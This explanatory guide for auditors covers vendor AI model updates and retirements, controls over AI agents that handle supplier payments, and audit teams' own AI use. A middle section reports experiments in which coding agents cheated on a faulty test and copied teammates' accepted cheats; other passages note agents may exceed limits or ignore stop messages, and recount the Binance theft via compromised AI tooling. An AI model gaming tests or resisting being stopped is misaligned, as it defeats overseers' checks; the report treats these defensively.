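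A right to audit lets auditors visit the vendor and obtain information about its controls, as IIA-Australia explains. According to Software Contract Negotiation, a consultancy's website, some buyers treat the clause as boilerplate and then cannot exercise the right when they need it. The consultancy sells help with such clauses, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but an auditor can easily check whether the company has ever used the right.

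For a SOC 2 report, the vendor hires an independent accountant to examine its controls. The report always covers security, but the vendor decides whether to add processing integrity, the topic closest to accuracy. A Type 1 report covers the design of controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers how they operated, typically over 12 months, and comes out some months after that period ends. If the period ended in December 2025 and the auditor reads the report in November 2026, it gives her no evidence about most of the past year. She should look for the exceptions the accountant reported, the subcontractors the vendor left out, and the controls the vendor expects its customers to operate. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also has a stated scope, which may not include the product the manufacturer buys.

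The vendor's documentation can show that a new version is better on average without showing that it is better for a particular customer. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compared how well different versions of several models judged search results. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was replaced with version 3.5, the rate of regressions, meaning cases the newer version handled worse, was 4.8% with a simple prompt and 11.5% with a more complex one. A vendor can't publish that rate for a prompt it has never seen, so customers need to run their own tests. Even for conventional models, the Federal Reserve's guidance calls for banks to validate a vendor's model when the vendor withholds the code.

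### An update with notice

If the vendor emails the manufacturer that it will retire the current model in 60 days, the email has to reach someone who will act on it. If it goes to an employee who opened the account and has since left, the 60 days may pass unnoticed. Anthropic advises customers who reach its models through a cloud platform to check retirement dates themselves instead of relying on an email.

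In the first week, engineers use the inventory to find every system that runs on the old model. They then run 500 past invoices through both versions. They should also try the new version with an adjusted prompt, because *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), an account by a company with over a dozen AI products, cautions against judging a new model by a prompt that doesn't suit it. They also check that every expected field is still there. A replacement model can drop data fields without causing a crash (news.baeke.info, 2026), so an invoice could lose its currency field unnoticed.

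The threshold also needs retesting, because a score of 95 from the new model may not indicate the same chance of error as before. For example, the old version might post 380 of the 500 invoices automatically and get 4 wrong, an error rate of 1.1%. At the same threshold, the new version might post 430 and get 9 wrong, or 2.1%. Raising the threshold to 98 might reduce that to 385 posted and 4 wrong. But because the engineers chose 98 using these same invoices, they need to confirm it on new ones.

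Rechecking only the invoices on which the new model has low confidence is not enough. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that the new model's confidence was the best predictor of cases broken by an update on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, but not on harder mathematics or code.

In the fourth week, the accounts manager decides to send one invoice in ten to the new version, with the threshold at 98. Over a month that produces about 380 automatic postings, which staff can recheck in 19 hours. If the results are bad, engineers switch everything back to the old version the same day.

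The company can use the old model only until the vendor retires it. After that, requests to it fail, and a rollback means switching to another model the company has already tested or doing all the work by hand, which is about four times the clerks' current load. The accounts manager therefore has to make her final decision before the retirement date, and the auditor can check whether she did and whether she had the test results when she decided.

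Many teams replace retired AI models too late. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of open-source applications, found that four in five moves away from a retired model happened after it had stopped working, and the share was higher when the provider gave less notice. Companies with paid staff may do better than open-source projects.

Some platforms let the customer choose what happens when a model version reaches its retirement deadline. Microsoft offers three settings for its standard service: move to a new version when it becomes the default, move only when the old one retires, or never move, in which case the system stops. An automatic move can put an untested model to work on live invoices, which is harder to notice than a system that has stopped. When Microsoft retired two versions of GPT-4o on Azure in March 2026, it moved standard customers to GPT-5.1. An auditor can look up the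 setting in a few minutes.

### The same update without notice

Suppose the vendor makes the change on a Wednesday without telling anyone. The following Monday, the engineers' weekly rerun of past invoices gives far more changed answers than usual. This puts in doubt the roughly 880 automatic postings made since the last normal run, a week earlier. The accounts manager pauses automatic posting, and clerks recheck the 880 in about 44 hours, starting with the largest amounts and any due for payment. Engineers ask the vendor what happened, but the manager can't wait for a reply, which may never come. She restarts automatic posting only if the changed system passes the tests she would have required had the vendor given notice.

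Without the weekly rerun, several thousand postings could go through before the monthly recheck revealed a serious decline.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper way to detect when the model behind an API has changed. The method searches for short prompts on which the model is almost evenly split between two first words. Even a tiny change in the model tends to make one of those words disappear from its answers. The paper reports lasting changes at eight of 53 endpoints checked daily for 23 days. In one case, the host Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model, and had recorded this in its public changelog. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per endpoint a year.

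The customer can use this test only if it can send its own prompts to the model, which a finished invoice product may not allow. The test also works best when temperature, the setting that controls randomness, is at its lowest, but Anthropic removed that setting from the October 2026 version of its interface. An alarm also doesn't show whether the change matters for invoices. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) distinguishes detecting drift from governing it, and someone still has to run the tests and have authority to stop the system.

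Better notice clauses would solve only part of the problem, because sometimes the provider doesn't know that its model's answers have got worse. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded answers from its Claude models for weeks before anyone detected them. At the peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to one model.

### AI switched on in existing software

Suppose the manufacturer has used the same recruitment software since 2022, and in a routine release the vendor adds a button that summarises each applicant's strengths. Nobody buys anything or signs a new contract, so neither the purchasing department nor the contract manager reviews the change. Within a month, recruiters may be reading the summaries instead of the applications, and the company has a second AI system in hiring, which is missing from its inventory.

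The owner of each application should read its release notes and keep new AI features off until someone has assessed them. The auditor can open the administrator's settings in the ten most important applications and compare the active AI features with the inventory. If the company cannot turn a feature off, it can tell staff what they may not use it for, but it then has to check whether they comply.

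Customers who use embedded AI also have to follow other companies' schedules for retiring models. Anthropic retired its Claude Opus 4 model on 15 June 2026. *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026*, from the data company Snowflake, set an earlier cutoff of 1 May and warned that queries naming the model would fail afterwards. A Snowflake customer who planned around Anthropic's date would have been six weeks late. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* gave a similar warning to people who build automations on that company's platform.

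### Many systems on one provider

Suppose 20 of the manufacturer's 152 known systems use the model that is about to retire. If each takes an engineer three days to test and adjust, the work takes 60 working days. One engineer can't finish it in 60 calendar days, which contain only about 43 working days. The company in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* went through this testing and adjusting roughly every 12 months, for every product built on the retiring model. The risk scores from the audit plan are a reasonable guide to which systems to test first and which to switch off temporarily.

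A second provider gives some protection against a model's retirement or an outage, but only if its product runs on another developer's model. Two vendors may use the same model, so the inventory should record the developer of the model behind each product, and the company should ask vendors who don't disclose it. Using a second provider also means maintaining two prompts and two sets of tests, which may be worth the effort for invoice matching but hardly for meeting notes.

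### Can small customers get audit rights?

Much of this advice works only if the customer can bargain. Smaller customers often have to accept the vendor's standard terms or do without the product. A vendor with 4,000 customers that let each of them audit it for two days a year would host 8,000 days of audits, enough to occupy about 36 auditors full time. It will refuse most of these audits, and a customer that pays €30,000 a year has little leverage to change its mind.

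One proposed answer is the pooled audit, in which several customers hire one auditor and share the findings. If 40 customers split a €60,000 audit equally, each pays €1,500. The European Banking Authority's outsourcing guidelines already let banks use pooled audits. Another proposed answer is a standard questionnaire that the vendor completes once for all its customers, which is cheaper but relies on the vendor's own answers. SOC 2 reports are also shared among customers, but the vendor pays for them and sets their scope. Customers in a pool could instead have their auditor examine how the vendor tests and announces model updates, which would help all of them.

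Small customers lack the bargaining power to negotiate site visits, but this matters less than it might seem. The manufacturer would learn almost nothing from visiting the vendor's offices about how often the model misreads its invoices. It can measure that itself, at the same cost per invoice as a large company. It most needs the vendor to provide a fixed version of the model, notice of changes with time to test them, and its own data back when it leaves. Some vendors offer these in their standard terms. If this vendor offers neither notice nor a fixed version, the accounts manager can still lower the maximum amount the system may post without a clerk.

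## AI agents that act with company permissions

A cap on automatic posting limits the damage because the invoice system can only record debts, which clerks can reverse before the payment run. Suppose the manufacturer now lets AI agents create suppliers, change suppliers' bank details, approve invoices and release payments.

### What changes when the system acts

An AI agent with company permissions can complete a transaction by mistake. If it accepts a forged letter about a supplier's new bank details, the next payment to that supplier goes to the forger, and the company may never recover the money.

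Each step also relies on the one before. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives the example of an agent making up an inventory figure, which causes later steps to order far too much or too little. If an invoice passes through five steps, each right 99% of the time, and no step catches an earlier error, about 4.9% of invoices will go wrong, or 245 of the manufacturer's 5,000 a month.

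The agent also holds credentials, the passwords, keys or digital tokens that identify it to the accounting software and the bank. Anyone who takes control of the agent can use them. *Back to the Future*, a post by two NIST security specialists, warns that agents may also exceed the limits set for them. For both reasons, the software that the agent calls should enforce those limits. IMDA likewise recommends that a company block a tool outright instead of instructing the agent not to use it.

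### The guidance so far

IMDA's framework is the most detailed current guidance. It is voluntary, but companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The first version came out in January 2026, and the current one, from May, adds examples from named companies. These are mostly the companies' own accounts, without error rates, so they are better evidence of what is feasible than of what works.

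NIST's work is at an earlier stage. Its February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), consists largely of questions, such as how to give an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST's cybersecurity centre has since released a summary of the responses and is still inviting comments (NCCoE, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*). A second project will adapt NIST's catalogue of security controls to AI. In October, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* listed single agents and groups of agents among the proposed topics, but offered an outline only for predictive AI.

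The audit profession has mostly published introductory material on agents. The IIA's *Agentic AI* (2026), a webinar in June, advised auditors to start thinking about agents even if their audit plan for the year did not cover them. KPMG and IIA Singapore's *The Agentic Opportunity* (2026) is a playbook on talent, security and governance. Auditors are not required to follow either one, and the US bank guidance does not cover agents, so the manufacturer's auditor would take most of her criteria from Singapore.

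### A register, an owner and a separate identity

The manufacturer needs a fuller record for an agent than an ordinary inventory entry. The register should list the agent's identity, its owner, the systems it can read or change, its limits, the other agents it can instruct, when its credentials expire and when someone last tested switching it off. IMDA recommends issuing every agent's identity from one central system so that the company can find and remove those it no longer needs.

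IMDA would let a company tie an agent's identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent. The last two are too weak, because a supervising agent can't be called to explain a loss to the board, and a department spreads responsibility across several people. Each agent's identity should trace back to a named person, however many agents stand in between.

An auditor can test this register of agents more easily than a list of chatbots, because an agent needs an account to post entries or make payments. She lists the accounts in the accounting software and the bank's payment portal, excludes those that belong to people, and checks whether the rest are in the register.

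This test misses agents that work through an employee's login. NIST describes this as a common practice that leaves companies unable to establish who did what. If an agent approves 90 invoices at three in the morning, the log might show a clerk's name, so the auditor should also look for employee accounts that work faster than a person could or at implausible hours.

Each agent therefore needs its own identity, and the log should record whether it acted independently or for a particular employee. Its credentials should also expire quickly, because anyone who steals a permanent key can keep using it. A token could, for example, be valid for only one payment run.

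According to IMDA, current login systems do not work well when an agent acts for several people with different permissions or starts other agents. Until these systems improve, the manufacturer can forbid its payment agents from doing either.

### Access and spending limits

The agent that posts invoices needs to read orders and delivery records and write postings, and it should have no other access. Restricting what agents can read also limits the problems they can spot. In one of IMDA's cases, the software company Stability Solutions gives its 26 agents as much information as possible so that they can warn engineers about problems such as a planned upgrade that clashes with a marketing campaign. Wide read access may be defensible there, but that doesn't justify letting a posting agent edit bank details.

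To test the limit, the auditor can instruct the posting agent to change a supplier's bank account in a test copy of the system. The accounting software should block the change. If the agent declines but the software would have allowed the change, the company is relying on the agent's prompt to prevent it.

Agents that come with purchased software also need limits. The drug company MSD restricts them by default to the vendor's own product, because vendors may not have tested what happens when their agents act in other systems.

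Spending limits cap the loss if the other controls fail. Suppose the manufacturer receives 4,800 invoices a month for less than €10,000 each, averaging €500, or about €114,000 in total per working day. The finance director might limit the payment agent to €10,000 a payment and €150,000 a day, and have the bank enforce both limits in case the fault is in the manufacturer's own software. Someone could still split a €36,000 invoice into four, so he adds a weekly limit per supplier. He also limits the supplier agent to ten changes of bank details a day.

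Terminal 3, a privacy technology company in Hong Kong, sets new limits for every run of its payroll agent. The HR director issues a credential that specifies which records the agent may use and caps the amount it may transfer at total base salaries plus a margin. Separate hardware then blocks and logs anything outside those terms, and the agent never receives salary figures or account numbers. However, a limit on the total does not verify that each employee's money reached the right account.

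### The Binance theft

In October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange (Scripps News, *North Korean hackers suspected in record $6.3 billion Binance crypto theft*, 2026). Binance blames North Korean hackers, but North Korea denies responsibility.

Binance's investigators found that the campaign behind the $6.3 billion theft began in June, according to Greig's *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft* (2026). An engineer trying to install a popular AI coding tool downloaded malicious software. The security team found it and replaced the device, but the attackers had already obtained important information about the engineer and the rest of the team. They then used fake job interviews and compromised Binance's internal AI tooling. These tools helped them reach the devices of engineers who worked on the exchange's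 wallets, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026).

The chief executive said that no single breach explained the theft, and the AI tool was one of several steps. The tool did not make a mistake, but an attacker who takes over an internal tool gets whatever access the company has given it.

The manufacturer's auditor can therefore ask what an intruder could do with an hour's control of the supplier agent. Under the limits above, the intruder could change ten bank accounts but could not pay anyone. She should ask the same about seemingly harmless assistants that can open files or run software on employees' computers.

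Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* that Binance later rebuilt systems and withdrew the affected engineers' credentials. Replacing a device, as Binance did in June, does not take back what an attacker has learned from it. After a similar incident, the manufacturer should cancel every credential that the device or agent could have exposed.

### Powers that no agent may combine

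Accounts departments have long stopped the person who sets up a supplier's record from also paying that supplier. Fraud then takes two people, and the second person may also notice an honest mistake. The manufacturer's agents have five powers between them, which make ten possible pairs. For nine of those pairs, the table gives the reason for forbidding one agent to hold both powers.

| | Change bank details | Post invoices | Approve invoices | Release payments |
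|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create suppliers | Allowed | No: could record a debt to an invented supplier | No: could approve an invented supplier's invoice | No: could pay an invented supplier |
| Change bank details | | No: could post a false invoice and redirect the payment | No: could approve a real invoice and redirect the payment | No: could redirect a payment, then restore the old details |
| Post invoices | | | No: could approve its own misreading | No: could pay a debt that it recorded wrongly |
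| Approve invoices | | | | No: could pay an invoice that nobody else accepted |

Because only one pair is allowed, the work takes at least four agents. Each needs a different owner, such as the purchasing manager for supplier records, the accounts manager for posting, the head of operations for approvals and the treasurer for payments. If the accounts manager owned both the posting agent and the payment agent, she could change both, and the separation would depend on her honesty. IMDA's rule of thumb is that people should not give an agent more authority than they have themselves. So if the accounts manager may not both record a debt and pay it, her agents together should not be able to do both either.

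A company without four suitable managers should leave the release of payments to a person.

A supervising agent can defeat the separation of duties even if no one changes a permission. Companies often have one agent coordinate several specialised ones. If that agent can instruct both the supplier agent and the payment agent, it effectively has the powers of both. The auditor should therefore count the powers of every agent it can direct as its own. A supervising agent could still track progress, as long as the payment agent acts only on approved invoices in the accounting system and ignores payment requests sent by message.

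None of these agents should be able to change its own permissions, limits or log. Even then, four agents with four owners may all run on the same model, so all four could accept the same convincing forgery. The fixed rule that requires an order and a delivery record protects against that better than a fifth agent would.

### Whether people can still approve

IMDA recommends human approval before irreversible steps, such as making payments or deleting data. Approving every posting, invoice and payment would require people to make 15,000 decisions a month. At three minutes each, that would take 750 hours, three times as long as checking every invoice by hand.

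In practice, people asked to approve an agent's actions would start approving them in seconds. NIST calls this consent fatigue and compares it to a known attack in which criminals send login requests to an employee's phone until the employee accepts one. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* describes a broader form of the problem, in which institutions assume that oversight at human speed will be enough.

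The manufacturer can reserve approval for the decisions where a person adds most:

| Decision | Number a month | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments of €10,000 or more | 200 | 3 | 10 |
| Changed bank details, with a call to the supplier on a number already on file | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| New suppliers | 40 | 15 | 10 |

This leaves 4,800 smaller payments that no person approves, although they are just as hard to recover. The company can hold each one until the next morning so that it can still be cancelled. Overnight, monitoring software compares the payments with each supplier's earlier invoices, looks for duplicates and flags any account that changed in the past month. Monitoring can reasonably replace approval for ordinary payments if they are held this way, because otherwise an alert may reach the treasurer only after the money has gone.

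Monitoring cannot replace the phone call to confirm new bank details, because the changed record will match the forged letter. Monitoring also mainly finds patterns that someone thought to look for.

IMDA describes a similar way of sorting an agent's work at Dayos, which sells office automation. Dayos rates each type of internal IT request by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review it. Its agent resolves 60% of requests without an engineer, and a reviewer regularly audits a sample. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos puts password resets and access requests in the lowest tier because it considers them fully reversible. An auditor should question that rating, because a second password reset doesn't undo what an impostor did after the first.

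The approvers need checking too. IMDA suggests measuring how often they overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. A low rate of overruling is ambiguous, as it was for the recruiters, but an approval given within 20 seconds shows that the approver did not phone the supplier. The auditor can also plant a few false changes of bank details, as she planted errors for the clerks. If nobody is available to approve a request, it should wait, and IMDA advises denying the action by default.

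### Using one agent to check another

A second agent could review the first one's work, however much there is, but it may make the same errors. Recent experiments suggest that agents can also pick up bad practices from work they see.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running on one OpenAI model. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was faulty, so that every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade cheating to pass the test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. In the team experiments, agents could also read a record of their teammates' work, which usually labelled each program as accepted or rejected. The main results come from several of the experiments:

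| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work, working alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, and a sentence saying that work passing the tests is accepted | 33% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A record with an accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, and a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, almost always rejecting it | 34% |

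The sentence about acceptance had a large effect by itself. Of the 68 agents that worked alone and read it, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of the 68 team agents that had an empty record and did not read the sentence.

Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, but mostly before the cheat was accepted. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled in the record, and 82% if it was marked as accepted. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. But on the next problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

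The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, although it ran on the same model as the agents it reviewed. But its verdicts did not stop other agents from copying. Of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat, 59 went on to cheat themselves.

For the manufacturer, this suggests that a reviewing agent is useful if it can block actions before they take effect. The posting agents should not be able to browse each other's rejected work, though Vaid has not tested whether removing that access stops the spread. He also advises labelling work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see. An agent that behaves well alone may not do so in a group, so the auditor should test the agents together, with a planted violation in their shared record. None of the experiments examined whether one reviewer's leniency spreads to other reviewers, so it would be prudent to prevent reviewers from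 seeing each other's verdicts.

It is uncertain how far the results apply to accounts work. All the tasks were programming problems, Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and honest work could never pass. An agent that matches invoices can usually succeed honestly. The closest parallel is an invoice with no delivery record, which the agent cannot properly post. When the company measures the agent's performance, it should count sending such an invoice to a clerk as a success.

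The choice of model also matters. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so a company would have to test its own agents on its own work.

### Logs, alerts and a way to stop

An agent's log should record the prompt, output, model version and any blocked attempts. It should also give every step behind a payment the same reference number, so that an auditor can trace the payment from the bank back to the creation of the supplier record. The agent's written reasons are weaker evidence, since IMDA cautions that they may not reflect its actual reasoning.

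Some entries should trigger an alert, such as an attempt to do something forbidden, two suppliers with the same bank account, or a payment soon after a change of bank details. IMDA advises deciding in advance how to respond to each type of alert. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, while a serious one suspends the agent until someone has reviewed it. Too many alerts would bring back the fatigue the company was trying to avoid.

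A dependable way to stop an agent is to cancel its credentials in the accounting software and at the bank, so that its requests fail even if it keeps sending them. A message telling it to stop is just another prompt, which it may not follow. The treasurer should rehearse the cancellation about twice a year and record what the agent left unfinished and how long the bank took to start refusing payments. If the agent makes 60 payments an hour, ten more will go through during a ten-minute delay.

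Staff should then make the rest of that day's payments by hand. IMDA warns that people lose basic skills when agents take over routine work. If nobody can still prepare a payment run, the treasurer cannot stop the agent without stopping payments to every supplier.

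## AI used by audit, risk and compliance teams themselves

The auditor who tests the treasurer's AI agents may also use AI. If she asks a chatbot to summarise the agents' logs and pastes the summary into her report, the board receives any errors in it as part of her assurance. Audit, risk and compliance teams therefore need controls over their own AI tools, much like those they expect of the accounts department.

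### What the teams use AI for

The research company Gartner published two polls of internal auditors in 2026. Gartner (2026) asked 743 audit professionals which tasks they used generative AI for. The table combines its figures with one on pre-audit research from *Most chief audit executives can't tell you what AI is worth yet* (Markovic, 2026).

| Task | Share of the 743 using AI for it |
|---|---|
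| Research and brainstorming before an audit | 60% |
| Drafting issues, ratings or reports | 60% |
| Reviewing drafts | 41% |
| Risk assessment and audit planning | 35% |
| Audit testing | 30% |
| Managing the department's knowledge | 26% |
| Quality reviews | 12% |

The other poll, from May, covered 161 heads of internal audit. According to Gartner (2026), 38% had an AI strategy, 39% were developing one and 23% had none. Gartner also reports that 93% of audit leaders used AI to some extent, although Markovic says this figure covers leaders and auditors combined. Both polls took place in webinars, so people interested in the subject may be overrepresented.

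Only 15% said their department routinely used AI in formal ways, and about half described individual, ad hoc use. The 93% therefore mostly means that auditors have a chatbot and use it as they see fit. The obstacle that respondents named most often, at 48%, was unclear expectations about how to use the tools.

The IIA's *AI Prompting for Internal Auditors* includes a planning prompt for comparing the audit plan with a list of staff skills and marking the audits for which the team lacks expertise. Another is for generating a script that searches a whole payment file for duplicate invoice numbers, split transactions and payments that the same person submitted and approved. The manufacturer's auditor could run such a script on all 60,000 invoices from a year instead of a sample.

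Where fixed rules can do an audit test, it is better to have AI write the rules than apply them. An auditor looking for duplicates among 60,000 invoices can test an AI-written script just by adding a few duplicates to a copy of the file, whereas if a model read the invoices itself, she would have to estimate its error rate from a sample.

Compliance teams use AI to screen customers for money laundering, review contracts and track changes in the rules. An AI assistant might read regulators' notices every morning and list those that affect the company. The worst errors it can make are omissions, and a compliance officer can check for them by comparing a month of its lists with the regulators' indexes of publications.

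### When an AI output can serve as audit evidence

Audit methods designed for manual work with predictable tools provide little guidance on auditors' own use of AI. Shah (2026) argues in *Evolving Internal Audit Methodology in the Age of AI* that these methods, including their standards for evidence, are becoming misaligned with the way auditors now work. An auditor can reasonably use an AI output as evidence if four conditions hold.

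An auditor who uses an AI assistant has to know the source of its answers. If it answers from its training data, it might still tell a bank's auditor to check for annual model reviews, which the US agencies dropped in April 2026. If she gives it the current guidance and has it cite the relevant paragraph, she can see which text the answer came from.

She also needs to record the prompt and the model version. The IIA tells auditors to keep the prompt, document how they validated the output, and separate AI-assisted analysis from their own conclusions. Its list does not include the model version, but without that record nobody can tell later whether the vendor had changed the model. She should record the product as well. In *Herculean* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2026), tests on audit tasks found that the same DeepSeek model got between 16% and 47% of cases right, depending on the agent software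 around it.

Someone must then check the output against the original records, which is practical only if the output points to them. In *EAIR* (2026), AI auditors examined records of other agents' work. One model had to tie each finding to a step in the record and quote it word for word, and software checked this before the model could submit. Other readers could trace 98.8% of its findings completely. When the same model had only a short free-text prompt, without these tools or checks, the figure was 48.3%. Switching to another vendor's model made a difference of only about three percentage points. A traceable finding can still be wrong, because a model can quote a real passage and misunderstand it.

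Finally, a named reviewer has to sign. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) proposes a design in which ordinary software produces the evidence, in records the AI cannot alter, and the AI only sorts that evidence and drafts findings. The reviewer checks the cited records rather than relying on the AI's summary, because people tend to defer to fluent writing and a signature based only on the summary adds very little assurance.

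### What to re-perform when an assistant reads 200 contracts

Suppose the manufacturer's auditor wants to know which supplier contracts renew automatically unless the company cancels in time. She gives an AI assistant 200 contracts and asks for a yes or no on each, with the page number and exact wording. It reports 60 contracts with such a clause, 135 without and 5 that it cannot read.

Her first check does not involve the assistant. She compares the 200 files with the payment records and finds 12 regular suppliers with no contract in the folder. No summary of the folder could have revealed them. She then re-performs part of the reading:

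| The assistant's answer | What the auditor re-performs | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 contracts have the clause | Reads every quoted clause and looks for later amendments | 3 hours | 57 right; amendments had removed the clause from 3 |
| 135 do not | Reads 45 of them in full, chosen at random | 15 hours | 2 have the clause |
| 5 are unreadable | Reads all 5 from better copies | Under 2 hours | 1 has the clause |

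The "no" answers take the most time because they come with no quotation to check. They are also a known weakness, and *ContractEval* (2025), a test of 19 models on 41 kinds of contract risk, separately measures how often a model wrongly answers that there is no related clause.

Two misses in 45 suggest about six among the 135. Since she chose the 45 at random, she can say with 95% confidence that the assistant missed no more than 15. The work took about 20 hours, while reading all 200 contracts at 20 minutes each would have taken 67.

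That is enough if she is testing whether the purchasing department records its cancellation dates, because the confirmed clauses give her plenty of cases. But if purchasing will use her list to decide what to cancel, missing a dozen contracts could be expensive. She could search the other 90 for words such as "renew" and "successive", or spend another 30 hours reading them all.

She can also test the assistant beforehand by inserting the clause, in unusual wording, into copies of ten contracts. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025) uses the same idea on a larger scale, with ten types of planted contradiction.

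The assistant might also describe the contracts as "generally low risk". The auditor should leave that sentence out of her file, because she has to reach her own conclusion from the clauses and the money involved.

### What experiments have found

Error rates on audit and compliance tasks vary widely and depend a good deal on how each test is designed. Some of the lowest scores are in *AuditFraudBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026), which built its test from US enforcement cases against 84 companies. It gave eight models 294 passages of management commentary, all misleading. GPT-5.5 flagged 4.1% of them, and the best model, a version of Qwen, flagged 24.5%.

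The models were given only the passage, while the people who labelled it also had the enforcement record. An auditor would compare the text with the accounts, so the test mainly shows that fraud is hard to detect from a company's own description of its results. Because every passage was fraudulent, the test also cannot show how often a model would wrongly flag an honest company. On another task, five of the models scored 100%, but all 34 cases had the same right answer. GPT-5.5 did somewhat better at sorting frauds into five types, with 52% right, compared with 37% for always choosing the most common type.

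Peng and colleagues tested whether AI agents could recalculate figures in real company filings. In each of 67 cases, an agent had to find a reported figure and work out from related figures what it should have been. The best of 30 combinations of model and agent software got both figures right in 54.7% of cases. Most failures were errors in the calculated value, which is a reason to leave arithmetic to a spreadsheet.

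Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models*, planted single errors in real financial statements and gave GPT-4 the transactions behind them. GPT-4 recognised every faulty statement and raised no false alarms on correct ones. It identified the faulty entry 74% of the time, but completed all the steps, from spotting the error to citing the accounting standard and correcting the statement, in only 4.1% of cases. GPT-4 is long out of date, but a team testing a new tool should still score each step separately, because a tool that detects errors well may fail at later steps.

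Auditors often have to discover that a document is missing and persuade someone to produce it, a difficulty that most tests of AI leave out. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), for example, agents complete auditors' working papers for six invented companies, and they receive the audit plan, the assessed risks and most of the documents they need.

For money laundering, Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, used synthetic alerts:

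| Method | Escalated alerts that were truly suspicious | Suspicious alerts it escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 18% | 78% |
| Language model alone | 31% | 60% |
| Model analysing the network of transactions | 46% | 71% |
| Language model with retrieved evidence and checks | 53% | 75% |

The language model alone also invented bank policy at a rate of 14%, which fell to 2% when the evidence and checks were added. The fixed rules still missed the fewest suspicious alerts but raised many false alarms. A bank that replaced its rules with the best system tested would save analysts a lot of time but miss slightly more suspicious alerts.

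*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a live trial at the researchers' own bank, OCBC in Singapore. A predictive model looked for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money, and a language model wrote the reasons for each alert. In one month, analysts confirmed 89% of the new system's alerts, compared with 61% under the old rules. Monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302, so confirmed cases rose from roughly 129 to 269.

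The analysts read the AI's reasons before deciding, which may have influenced some confirmations. In tests on past cases, about one in five true money mules scored below the alert threshold. Those tests covered only customers someone had reviewed, so nobody knows how many mules were among the rest. The language models tested sometimes overstated the figures behind an alert by a factor of ten.

*XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) tested contract review using checklists from the official commentary on Japanese model contracts. It reports that Claude Opus 5.5 covered 47.8% of the checklist points when it reviewed single clauses for a client's risks. The same model graded the answers, so the score could be too high or too low.

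*GDPval* (Patwardhan, 2026), a broader test, is more favourable and finds that the best models are approaching industry experts in the quality of finished work. OpenAI selected 44 occupations for it, including auditors and compliance officers, but this finding is for all of them together. Newer models than those in most of these tests are now available and probably make fewer errors. An audit team still has to test its own tool on its own documents, as the auditor did with the contracts.

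### When the checker shares the errors

To save the 15 hours of reading, the auditor might give the contracts to a second assistant and read only those on which the two disagree. Suppose each assistant gives the wrong answer on 8% of contracts. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 8% × 8%, or 0.64%, of contracts.

Their errors are unlikely to be independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI judge which of two answers was better. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. With that correlation, the share of contracts that both assistants get wrong would be:

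0.08 × 0.08 + 0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92 = 4.8%

That is nine or ten contracts out of 200, and none of them would reach the auditor, because the assistants would agree. The correlation might differ for contracts, but she has no reason to assume it is zero.

Correlation between judges reduces the benefit of adding more. Hossain and colleagues calculate that *n* judges with average correlation *ρ* are equivalent to *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*) independent judges. In their main test, five smaller models, each run with two prompt styles, served as ten judges. The average correlation was 0.21, so the ten provided only about as much information as 3.5 independent judges.

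Choosing another vendor may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from one developer shared more errors, but Hossain and colleagues found hardly any difference between judges from the same provider and judges from different ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between two kinds of AI judge. Hossain and colleagues did find a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and smaller open ones, but the smaller ones were wrong about a third of the time. An auditor who used one as a second reader would therefore have many disagreements to resolve.

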